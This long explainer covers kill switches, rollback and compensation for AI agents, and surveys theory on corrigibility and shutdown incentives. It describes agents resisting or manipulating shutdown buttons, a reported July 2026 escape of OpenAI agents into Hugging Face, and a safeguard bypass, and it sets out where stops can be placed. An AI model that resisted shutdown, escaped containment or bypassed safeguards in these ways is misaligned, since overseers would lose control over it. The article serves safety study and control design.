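# Kill switches and versioning as controls for AI systems

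## What it means to stop an AI system or return it to an earlier version

A kill switch is a dedicated means of halting all or part of an AI system, regardless of the system's output. Versioning means recording every part of a system that shapes its behaviour, so that its operators can restore a known earlier state. Kill switches come from factory machinery and versioning from software engineering. Both have become matters of AI policy since companies began to deploy agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through other software with little human supervision. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a faulty agent can liquidate a portfolio or erase a filesystem, whereas a faulty chatbot misinforms its user.

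In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an agent to reorder supplies. On Tuesday, the agent processes an ambiguous notice from a supplier and wrongly records in its memory that gloves are now sold by the single box. The supplier actually sells them in cartons of ten, so when a ward needs 40 boxes, the agent orders 40 cartons, or 400 boxes. By the time a storekeeper notices on Thursday, the agent has sent three such orders, each for a different ward.

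### The parts of a deployed system

The AI model is only one component of the product that the hospital uses.

| Part | What it is | In the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that turn input into output | A language model that an AI developer hosts |
| Inference engine | The software that runs the model and produces its output | Runs in the developer's data centre |
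| Instructions | Standing text that the model receives with every task | "Keep two weeks' stock of each item" |
| Orchestrating program | Ordinary software that calls the model, runs the actions it requests and holds its access to other services | Runs on a hospital server |
| Tools | The functions that the orchestrating program can run on request | Stock lookup, catalogue search, order form |
| Credentials | Keys, passwords or tokens that let a program use an account or service | The login for the supplier's site |
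| Memory | Notes and records that the system keeps between tasks | What each supplier sells, and in what units |

These parts rarely have a single owner. Here the developer holds the weights and the inference engine, the hospital runs the orchestrating program, and the supplier controls the account that the credential opens. Each could halt the agent, but at a different point and with different side effects.

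A language model only produces text, so the orchestrating program has to place any orders. It first combines the instructions, the relevant memory and a description of the tools into one input. The inference engine runs the model on that input and returns text. If the text contains a request in an agreed format, such as an order for 40 units of an item, the program parses it, checks it against any rules its programmers wrote, and submits the order with the hospital's credential. It then includes the supplier's reply in the next input and repeats the process.

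A model's request has no effect unless the program running the agent carries it out, so ordinary software can halt an agent without the model's cooperation. The program can refuse one kind of request, refuse all of them, or stop calling the model. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) takes the same view of industrial kill switches, where the ability to halt a process lies outside it. The paper's own research concerns people who lack that control, such as the owner of a website that somebody else's agent is attacking. The owner can only put text on the page and hope that the agent halts when it reads it. This depends on the model's compliance, so it is a much weaker control than a switch in the program running the agent.

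Even a switch in the program works only if the agent cannot use its tools to reach the switch or to start work elsewhere that would continue after the program stops. An agent that can run code on other machines may meet neither condition.

### Throttling, pausing, shutting down and withdrawing

People use "kill switch" loosely for several responses of different strength. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives put forward in July 2026, covers three of these responses. Companies that build the most capable systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down what they have built, according to a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

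Throttling slows a system or narrows what it may do while it keeps running. The hospital could limit its agent to one order an hour, or to orders under a certain price. Pausing suspends the work but keeps its state, so the agent can continue from the same point once someone has looked at the problem. Shutting down ends the running process, and any later work has to start from the beginning.

Withdrawal takes a model out of use, so that nobody can begin new work with it. It therefore affects every system built on that model, including the ones that were behaving well. Perez describes a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages, ending on July 1. The withdrawal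 stopped the use that the government objected to, but it had poor selectivity, meaning that it also stopped a great deal of legitimate activity. Withdrawal also requires that the developer host the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it.

### The emergency stop in industry

Engineers settled many of the design questions for machines decades ago. The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off to avert or reduce hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. The stop must always be available and must override every other function of the machine without disabling other protections, such as a mechanism for releasing trapped people. Once triggered, it stays in effect until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

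Two further rules in ISO 13850 bear on AI. The designer must ensure that the person at the button doesn't have to think about what pressing it will cause, and the emergency stop must complement other safeguards, not replace them. The European Commission's guidance on the button, *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), also separates emergency stops from other safeguards. It classes light curtains and laser scanners, which halt a machine automatically when someone comes too close, as protective devices. In the hospital, a rule in the orchestrating program that rejects any order of more than 50 units would be a similar automatic safeguard. The kill switch is for cases that such safeguards miss, such as an order for 40.

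Even a good stop button works only if someone presses it. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes, although a marked stop button was beside them, before a transit employee pressed it. The man died ten days later.

A companion standard on electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), defines three categories of stop. According to *Stop Categories*, a manual page from the robot maker Universal Robots, a category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to an orderly halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. Emergency stops must generally be category 0 or 1, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, with an exception where keeping the power on prevents a further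 hazard and the machine monitors whether it stays still.

The categories exist because cutting power abruptly can do harm. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that drops its load when it loses power. The designer aims for a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and halting it causes none. Most factory machines are in a safe state when they are switched off.

Cutting the power to a walking robot can be dangerous. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Siemens on a small humanoid robot that picks up and drops objects beside a conveyor. If the robot lost power in mid-step, it would fall, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is to stand still, powered and balancing, which requires its own control software to keep working. The team surrounded the robot with conventional safety equipment,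 including a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety-rated controller. They could use established methods to account for everything until the stop command left that controller, but they could not certify how the robot responded, because its response depended on the same software that the stop was supposed to override.

The design does handle one failure cautiously. If the wireless link between the controller and the robot breaks, the robot stands still. Engineers call such a control "fail closed" because a fault in the control itself blocks activity.

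The stop categories apply to software agents only by analogy. Killing the hospital's orchestrating program in the middle of an order resembles category 0. It is fast, but it may leave nobody sure whether the order went through. Letting the program finish or cancel the current order before it ends resembles category 1. Pausing the program with everything still loaded is closest to category 2. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposed scheme for supervising autonomous robots, makes a related distinction between withdrawing a system's authority to act and physically halting it. The hospital could immediately bar its agent from opening new orders and take a few more seconds to close the current one.

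The safe state of a software agent also depends on who relies on it. If the purchasing agent halts and nobody else orders gloves, the wards run out, so its safe state includes a human buyer who takes over. On a larger scale, abruptly shutting down AI systems could disrupt daily life because power grids and financial systems are so interconnected, according to an explainer in The Indian Express (2026). Under those conditions, the ISO rule that the person at the button need not weigh the consequences is hard to satisfy unless someone has worked them out beforehand. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that such legal instruments rarely specify what counts as one.

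### Why the weights do not identify a version

Halting the hospital's agent leaves the false note in its memory. To correct the agent, the hospital needs a record of what it was like before Tuesday. Such a record is called a version, and it contains the combination of weights, instructions, tools, settings and stored memory that together determine how the system behaves.

A record of an AI system's version needs to include more than the model's weights. In the hospital, the weights were the same on Monday, when the agent ordered correctly, and on Wednesday, when it did not. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a commercial example. Perez describes them as one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, programs that sorted incoming requests and diverted those touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. It released Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted,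 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. A method of bypassing the safeguards prompted the government's order, and Anthropic trained another classifier to block that method before access returned. A record of only the weights would not have distinguished the two products or included the change that allowed the models back.

The usual way to identify a file exactly is a hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. Eide and Holt point out that hashes are unstable by design for systems that go on learning in use, that load small add-on sets of weights, or that look up documents as they work. Such a system may have a new hash every day without anything being wrong. They propose to approve a range of permitted change in advance and to measure how far the system has moved outside it:

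Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

Here B is the region of states that the certifier approved, S(t) is the system's state at time t, and d is the distance from that state to the nearest point of the region. Δ is zero while the system stays inside the region and grows as it drifts out. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can compute Δ as a single number. In practice an operator would watch indirect measures, such as test scores and output statistics. The scheme is useful for detecting when a system has drifted too far, but it doesn't provide an exact state to go back to, so an operator who wants to restore Monday's agent still needs a saved copy of its memory from that day.

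Eide and Holt treat separately the case where the system's surroundings change but the system does not. Suppose the supplier really had begun to sell gloves by the single box. Monday's version would then be the faulty one, and the hospital would gain nothing by restoring it. Here they prescribe certifying the system again or revising the conditions it is approved for.

### Stop, rollback and compensation

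On Thursday the hospital has three jobs to do, and doing one of them does not accomplish the others.

The first control is the stop. The storekeeper calls the IT department, which blocks the ordering tool so that no fourth order goes out. The block does not cancel the three earlier orders. One has arrived, one is on a lorry, and the supplier has not yet packed the last. The false note is still in the agent's memory, so the agent would repeat the mistake as soon as somebody unblocked the tool.

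The next step is a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version or saved state. The IT department restores the memory from a checkpoint, a copy it saved on Monday night. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves through use, distinguishes containment, which ends an effect in progress, from repair, which changes the state that later tasks will draw on. It also distinguishes repairing a faulty item from repairing anything derived from it. If the agent had already used the false note to write a glove forecast for the finance department, deleting the note would not correct the forecast.

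Rolling back the system does not undo the glove orders. They require compensation, which means taking a new action to offset one that cannot be erased. The hospital sends back the first delivery and pays a restocking fee, refuses the second at the door, and asks the supplier to cut the third from 40 cartons to four. How much an operator can recover this way depends heavily on the kind of action, and payments are among the easier ones to offset.

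Some engineers use one term for both restoring an earlier state and compensating for actions already taken. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus compensating actions for whatever the agent has already committed, where such actions are available. Because they may not be available, there is good reason to name the two separately. The hospital can restore a file itself but depends on the supplier for the refund, so an operator who reports a successful "rollback" may have completed only the restoration.

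Monday's checkpoint has no record of the three orders, so the hospital must list them from the orchestrating program's logs before it can compensate for them. The missing record also makes it risky to restart the agent. *Physical AI* treats reaching a safe state, recovering the conditions for the task and resuming the task as three different outcomes, and the restored agent has reached only the first. Its stock records show a ward short of gloves and no delivery on the way. If the hospital restarts the agent before someone enters the amended order in its memory, it will reorder the four cartons that are already coming.

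## When an agent has reason to accept being switched off

The hospital's IT department could block its purchasing agent because the agent had no way to remove the block. An agent with wider access might be able to remove one, and since 2008 computer scientists and philosophers have tried to work out when it would have a reason to. Most of their work describes an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. An agent "prefers" one outcome to another if the first has the higher number, whether or not the agent feels anything.

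### Why most goals favour staying on

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took special care. He explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. The argument does not assume that the robot has a survival instinct. Staying on would also help a robot achieve many other goals, such as ordering gloves, and theorists call an aim that serves many different goals "instrumentally convergent".

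Omohundro's argument considers one goal at a time, as the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have several goals, and some may favour stopping. If the hospital's agent aimed only to keep the shelves full, it would have a reason to resist being switched off by the IT department. If it also aimed to follow the department's instructions, the outcome would depend on how much weight each aim had, which the argument does not settle.

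Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form by asking what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this reveals little about how an agent with one particular set of values will behave, and that feasible technical fixes would remove the threat. Serious work on such fixes began with a 2015 paper on shutdown buttons.

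### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) names the disposition that designers would want. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it remains correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

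They rejected simply adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent that still gained from misleading its programmers would have a reason to look for a way to do so that the penalty's wording didn't cover. They wanted an agent with no such reason.

To study when an agent would accept being switched off, researchers used a small model with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down after a press, and it should neither prevent a press nor cause one. Any system it builds should also obey the button. If no one presses the button, the agent should do its normal work.

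One natural design gives the agent its normal utility function until somebody presses the button, then switches to a different function that rewards shutting down. The difficulty is setting the size of that reward. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from continuing its work. If shutting down after a press gives it 3, the agent benefits from keeping people away from the button. If shutting down gives it 15, the agent benefits from getting people to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to alarm them into doing so. The agent has no reason to interfere either way only if the reward is exactly 10.

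The agent's prospects change as it works, so a fixed reward of 10 would soon be wrong. A technique called utility indifference, which Armstrong devised, adjusts the reward to match:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here U_N is the normal utility function, U_S is the one that rewards shutdown, and a is the agent's first action. After a press, the agent's utility is U_S plus f(a), a term that makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up any utility merely to change the chance of a press.

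The adjustment also has two serious faults. For example, an agent that writes the software for a fleet of construction machines would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make those machines obey the button, because the adjustment makes up for whatever the agent would lose if they failed to stop.

The other fault is that the formula gives the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever it is unlucky. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the formula assigns a value of 10.

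Even with a perfect formula, designers would have to define shutting down. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the work safely could keep parts of the agent running for days. Designers again face the problem of finding a safe state. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known design met all their requirements.

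### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an agent that aims to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The agent can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. The human's decision therefore gives the agent information about what is best for the human.

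Suppose the hospital's agent is considering a cheaper brand of gloves. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the nurses will accept the gloves, which would be worth +10 to the hospital, and a 0.4 probability that the nurses will throw them away, which would be worth −20. A human buyer knows which the nurses will do.

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for a buyer who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

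Waiting is the best option because the buyer blocks the change exactly when it would do harm. If the buyer instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the gloves are good or bad, waiting becomes less valuable. Wrongly blocking good gloves forfeits a gain of 10, and wrongly approving bad ones loses 20, so the value of waiting falls to 6 − (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20)e, or 6 − 14e. This is positive only if e is below 3/7, about 43%. If the buyer is wrong more often than that, the agent would do better to switch itself off.

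The agent's confidence matters as much as the buyer's reliability:

| Probability that the gloves are good | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting is best if the buyer errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | No error rate; a tie if the buyer never errs |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They also prove that when the agent is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. An agent that is certain the gloves are good has nothing to learn from the buyer, who might reject them by mistake.

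For an agent whose beliefs follow a bell curve, they express the advantage of waiting over the next best choice as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The mean and variance of the agent's estimate of the action's value are μ and σ². E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. Waiting is the worse choice for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example. The car can be fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would have little to do with whether the car was driving well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and reduces the agent's choice to five statistics.

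A designer can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the agent can get new information only from the human's decision. If the hospital's agent could learn the nurses' opinion some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

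Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection a year earlier. An agent can be uncertain about what satisfies people but certain of a faulty rule for finding out. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch result helps only if the agent is also uncertain about the rule.

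*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies agents that learn what a human wants from examples of the human's choices. In each of 1,000 simulated games, the agent saw 30 such choices, some of them mistaken. Agents that kept only a single best estimate of what the human wanted never waited for the human. The paper also proves that if consulting the human carries a penalty, an agent without uncertainty will avoid supervision even when the human never errs.

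Benavoli and colleagues are also concerned about the training data. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers and give those people no way to say that neither is better. A person with several competing values may then choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. The agent treats this inconsistency as human error, which weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot rank the two answers.

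### When the agent and the human know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a user asks an agent to delete some files. The computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent obtains some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

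| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, the user must decide without knowing the type of code. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4, if the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. So even though the agent and the user share a goal and the user reasons perfectly, under the best joint plan the agent acts without asking half the time.

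Garber and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. They also show that telling the human more can make deference less attractive. In a variant with three operating system versions, the agent always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number, but when the user can see the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking. Letting the agent send the user a limited message can also make deference less attractive.

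A complete report would work in the first example. If the agent could tell the user which code it had, the user would decide correctly in all four cases and the average would rise to 2. But for a real agent that has read thousands of documents, a complete report may be more than its supervisor can absorb. The model also makes other favorable assumptions, including that asking has no downside and that the agent and user interact only once.

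### Learning from interruptions

The off-switch game treats the agent's beliefs as given. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines what an agent learns if people keep interrupting it during training. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot loses the reward on those trips, which gives it an unintended reason to stay indoors.

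In one example, an agent can repeat a safe action with a reward of 0.9 per step, or follow a route with a reward of 1 per step that passes through a state where people may force it to take an action with no reward. Each later step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and the safe action 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will avoid the state where they happen.

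Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own choices come to match those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether an algorithm passes can depend on a single term in how it updates its estimates. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of each action in each situation. After a step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

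- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the weight on later rewards, s′ is the new situation, and Q is the current estimate. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. An interruption changes what the agent does but not this calculation, so Q-learning passes the test without modification. Sarsa fails because it uses the action the agent actually takes next, including one that a person forces on it, so its estimates include the loss from interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the calculation with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

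The proof holds only if the reward is correct, the number of situations is finite, and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions would prevent this exploration, so early in training the agent must sometimes carry on after a person presses the button. The chance that a press takes effect rises only gradually towards certainty. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it would be a flaw in an emergency stop.

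Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. The agent does not resist because it plans as though no further interruption will come, but for the same reason it would not prepare for one. They leave open how to build an agent that tidies up its work before a scheduled stop, and whether the result extends to policy search, a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers now apply to language models is policy search.

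### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to the shutdown button in 2024 and asked how general the difficulty was. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thorstad sets out the six assumptions behind his first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
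- It favours a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working back from them.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

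The second theorem, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer either that the shutdown button be pressed or that it not be pressed. A useful agent has to rank many outcomes finely, and some of those outcomes will differ in whether anyone pressed the button. The third theorem is that agents that care about the future may make sacrifices now to control the button later, and the more weight an agent gives to later rewards, the more it will sacrifice.

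Thorstad's main objection is that nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but drops it when told to. A request to stop could affect an agent in two ways. First, it is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Second, an agent that cares about respecting requests is not indifferent to tampering with the button after receiving one, so the last of the six assumptions fails.

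Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train such an aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still stop when they urgently warn it of a catastrophe. This reply is persuasive for catastrophes, where the stakes are clear and a warning is strong evidence, but weaker for something like a glove order, where a confident agent might reasonably attribute the request to a mistake by the buyer.

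Thornley's own remedy is to train agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good ten-minute run to a bad one, but would have no preference between ten minutes and twenty, and so no reason to delay a shutdown. Thorstad describes a test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in 2026, in which agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. The team scored each agent's neutrality by how evenly it spread its choices over the possible lengths:

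Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

With two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the longer game scores 0, and one that chooses each length half the time scores 1. The trained agents scored close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as the length of each game allowed.

That second measure obscures a drawback. Thorstad points out that a neutral agent plays the longer game only half the time, however many more coins it offers, so its losses have no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. A hospital, for example, would not want a purchasing agent that was indifferent between finishing the week's orders and stopping on Monday.

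### Making shutdown the first priority or the only goal

Benavoli and colleagues would keep the agent's interest in its work but rank the stop command above it. They first consider giving the agent a bonus for obeying the human's instruction about shutdown. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, obeying is worth more than one task, but an agent that could complete eleven tasks by ignoring the command would gain 110. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the agent could no longer tell a good task from a bad one.

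One solution is to give the agent a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown and uses the value of the tasks only to break ties. No amount of task value can then outweigh a command to stop, and the agent has no reason to switch itself off when the human wants it to stay on.

Giving a rule absolute priority can cause problems when an agent can't be certain of complying with it. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent with "do not kill" as its top priority might refuse to drive at all, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a stop command more manageable because it is clear, provided that the people and equipment around the agent can take over safely. But Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might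 use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

The model also takes the human's wish as given, so it does not cover an agent that talks people out of giving the command. Benavoli and colleagues leave the question of how to build such a utility into a real system to future work. Learning it from people's choices is risky because, if the training examples do not record whether the person wanted a shutdown in each case, the agent will learn to favour whichever outcome was more common.

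Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, the reverse of Omohundro's chess robot. They argue that developers could train it by reinforcement learning and that it would lack some of the dangerous motives that come with wanting to stay on. It could also serve as a tripwire. If developers put its off switch behind a security barrier and the AI shut itself down, they would know that it could get past such barriers.

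Soares and colleagues raised the main objection when discussing shutdown rewards that are set too high. An AI that wants to be switched off but cannot do it alone may threaten or harm people until they do it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this, but the proposal depends on the AI always having an easier way to reach its goal than threatening people.

### From incentives to trained models

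All these results assume an agent whose goals are already fixed, but a developer has to know which goals training will produce. Thorstad describes an attempt by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár to address this problem. They assume that training settles an agent's values only for the situations it met in training, and that every set of values consistent with those is equally likely. They construct a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. For any set of values that favours shutdown, swapping two of the numbers that represent it gives an equally likely set that favours carrying on, as long as the agent gives enough weight to the future. When there are many states the agent can keep returning to, only a small minority of the sets of values favour shutdown.

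Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. A model might likewise apply what it has learned about requests to stop to new cases. He accepts that models do not always generalise well, and how well they do so here is an empirical question. Lee and colleagues observe that the theoretical work, from Soares and colleagues to Nayebi's 2025 designs with proofs over a finite horizon, offers no way to measure whether a particular language model will comply with a particular signal. A later section covers attempts to measure this in current models.

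A theorem about incentives cannot establish that an outside control will hold, because that depends on what the agent can reach, regardless of what it prefers. Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on the problem of agents resisting shutdown but have not found a robust solution. Until they do, the theory is most useful for identifying which agents most need their switches kept out of reach, such as those that are confident of their objective or know much more than the people supervising them.

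## Where a stop can be placed and how it takes effect

Operators can keep a switch out of an agent's reach by building it into something the agent does not run. The hospital's IT department could tell the purchasing model to stop, block the ordering tool or cancel the login for the supplier's site. It could also disconnect the server from the network, turn the server off or ask the developer to stop producing output for the hospital.

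| Where the stop acts | What halts | What can keep running | Who controls it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Whatever the model stops requesting | Everything, if the model does not comply | Anyone whose text reaches the model | At the model's next output |
| Orchestrating program | One tool, all tools or all calls to the model | Jobs that the program has already started elsewhere | The operator | Before the next action |
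| Credentials | Use of one account or service | The model and its other tools | The service or the issuer of the credential | From seconds to hours |
| Inference engine | New output for one job or from one model | The orchestrating program and anything it has started | Whoever hosts the model | Within 35 seconds in OpenAI's research systems |
| Network | Traffic across a boundary | Everything inside the boundary | The network's operator | Seconds, if the means are ready |
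| Hardware | All computation on a chip or machine | Copies on other machines | The owner, or whoever licenses the chip | At once if the power goes, or when a licence runs out |

The outer controls depend less on the agent's own software, but they are usually less selective. Turning off the hospital's server would also stop every other program on it.

### Instructions, programs and credentials

An instruction to stop needs no special equipment, but it works only if the model obeys (discussed in a later section). It can also arrive late, because a model reads new text only when the orchestrating program calls it, and that program may be waiting for a slow tool to finish. The instruction is most useful for letting the agent finish in an orderly way. For example, the hospital could give its agent a minute to close the current order, then block the ordering tool whether or not the agent had done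 so.

The block belongs in the orchestrating program. Developers often build it as a feature flag, a setting that a running program looks up, so staff can change what the program does without reinstalling it. The hospital's program could check such a flag before each order. Switching the flag off would stop the next order and leave the stock lookup working.

A feature flag controls only the actions that pass through the program that checks it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the company's isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unleash, which sells feature flags, concedes that a flag would not have stopped them. It also distinguishes its product from the switch that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require, which only the companies that run the most powerful models could build.

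An automatic monitor can trigger a stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model and, before restoring it, added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

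That monitor reviews the whole session as well as each action. This helps in the hospital's case, where one order for 40 units of gloves looks normal but three such orders in two days might not. The arrangement still relies on the user, who wants the task finished and may dismiss an alarm too quickly.

Cancelling a credential works even when the operator has lost track of a program. If the supplier cancels the hospital's login, no copy of the agent can use it to place orders, wherever it runs. The agent can still use its other tools. Human buyers who share the login also lose access, which could be avoided by giving the agent a separate login.

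The speed of revocation depends on how the service checks credentials. Some services look up a login each time somebody uses it, so a cancellation takes effect immediately. Others issue a token and accept it until it expires, perhaps an hour later. A shorter token lifetime makes revocation faster but requires more frequent renewals. Revocation is harder when agents pass their access on to other agents, as a later section explains.

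### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI placed its main research kill switch one layer further out. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of November 9, 2026, describes a central system that tracks and can stop every research job that draws output from a model. These jobs include training runs, evaluations and large-scale data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

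1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and names an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The job attaches that identifier to each request that it sends to an inference engine.
4. Before running the model, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If it does, the engine returns the model's output.
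5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as terminated.
6. When the job next asks for output, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

Terminating a job's identifier blocks that job on every engine without affecting other jobs. A job may use several models on different engines, and an engine may serve several jobs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Shutting down an engine instead would interrupt other researchers' work, and the faulty job could continue on another engine.

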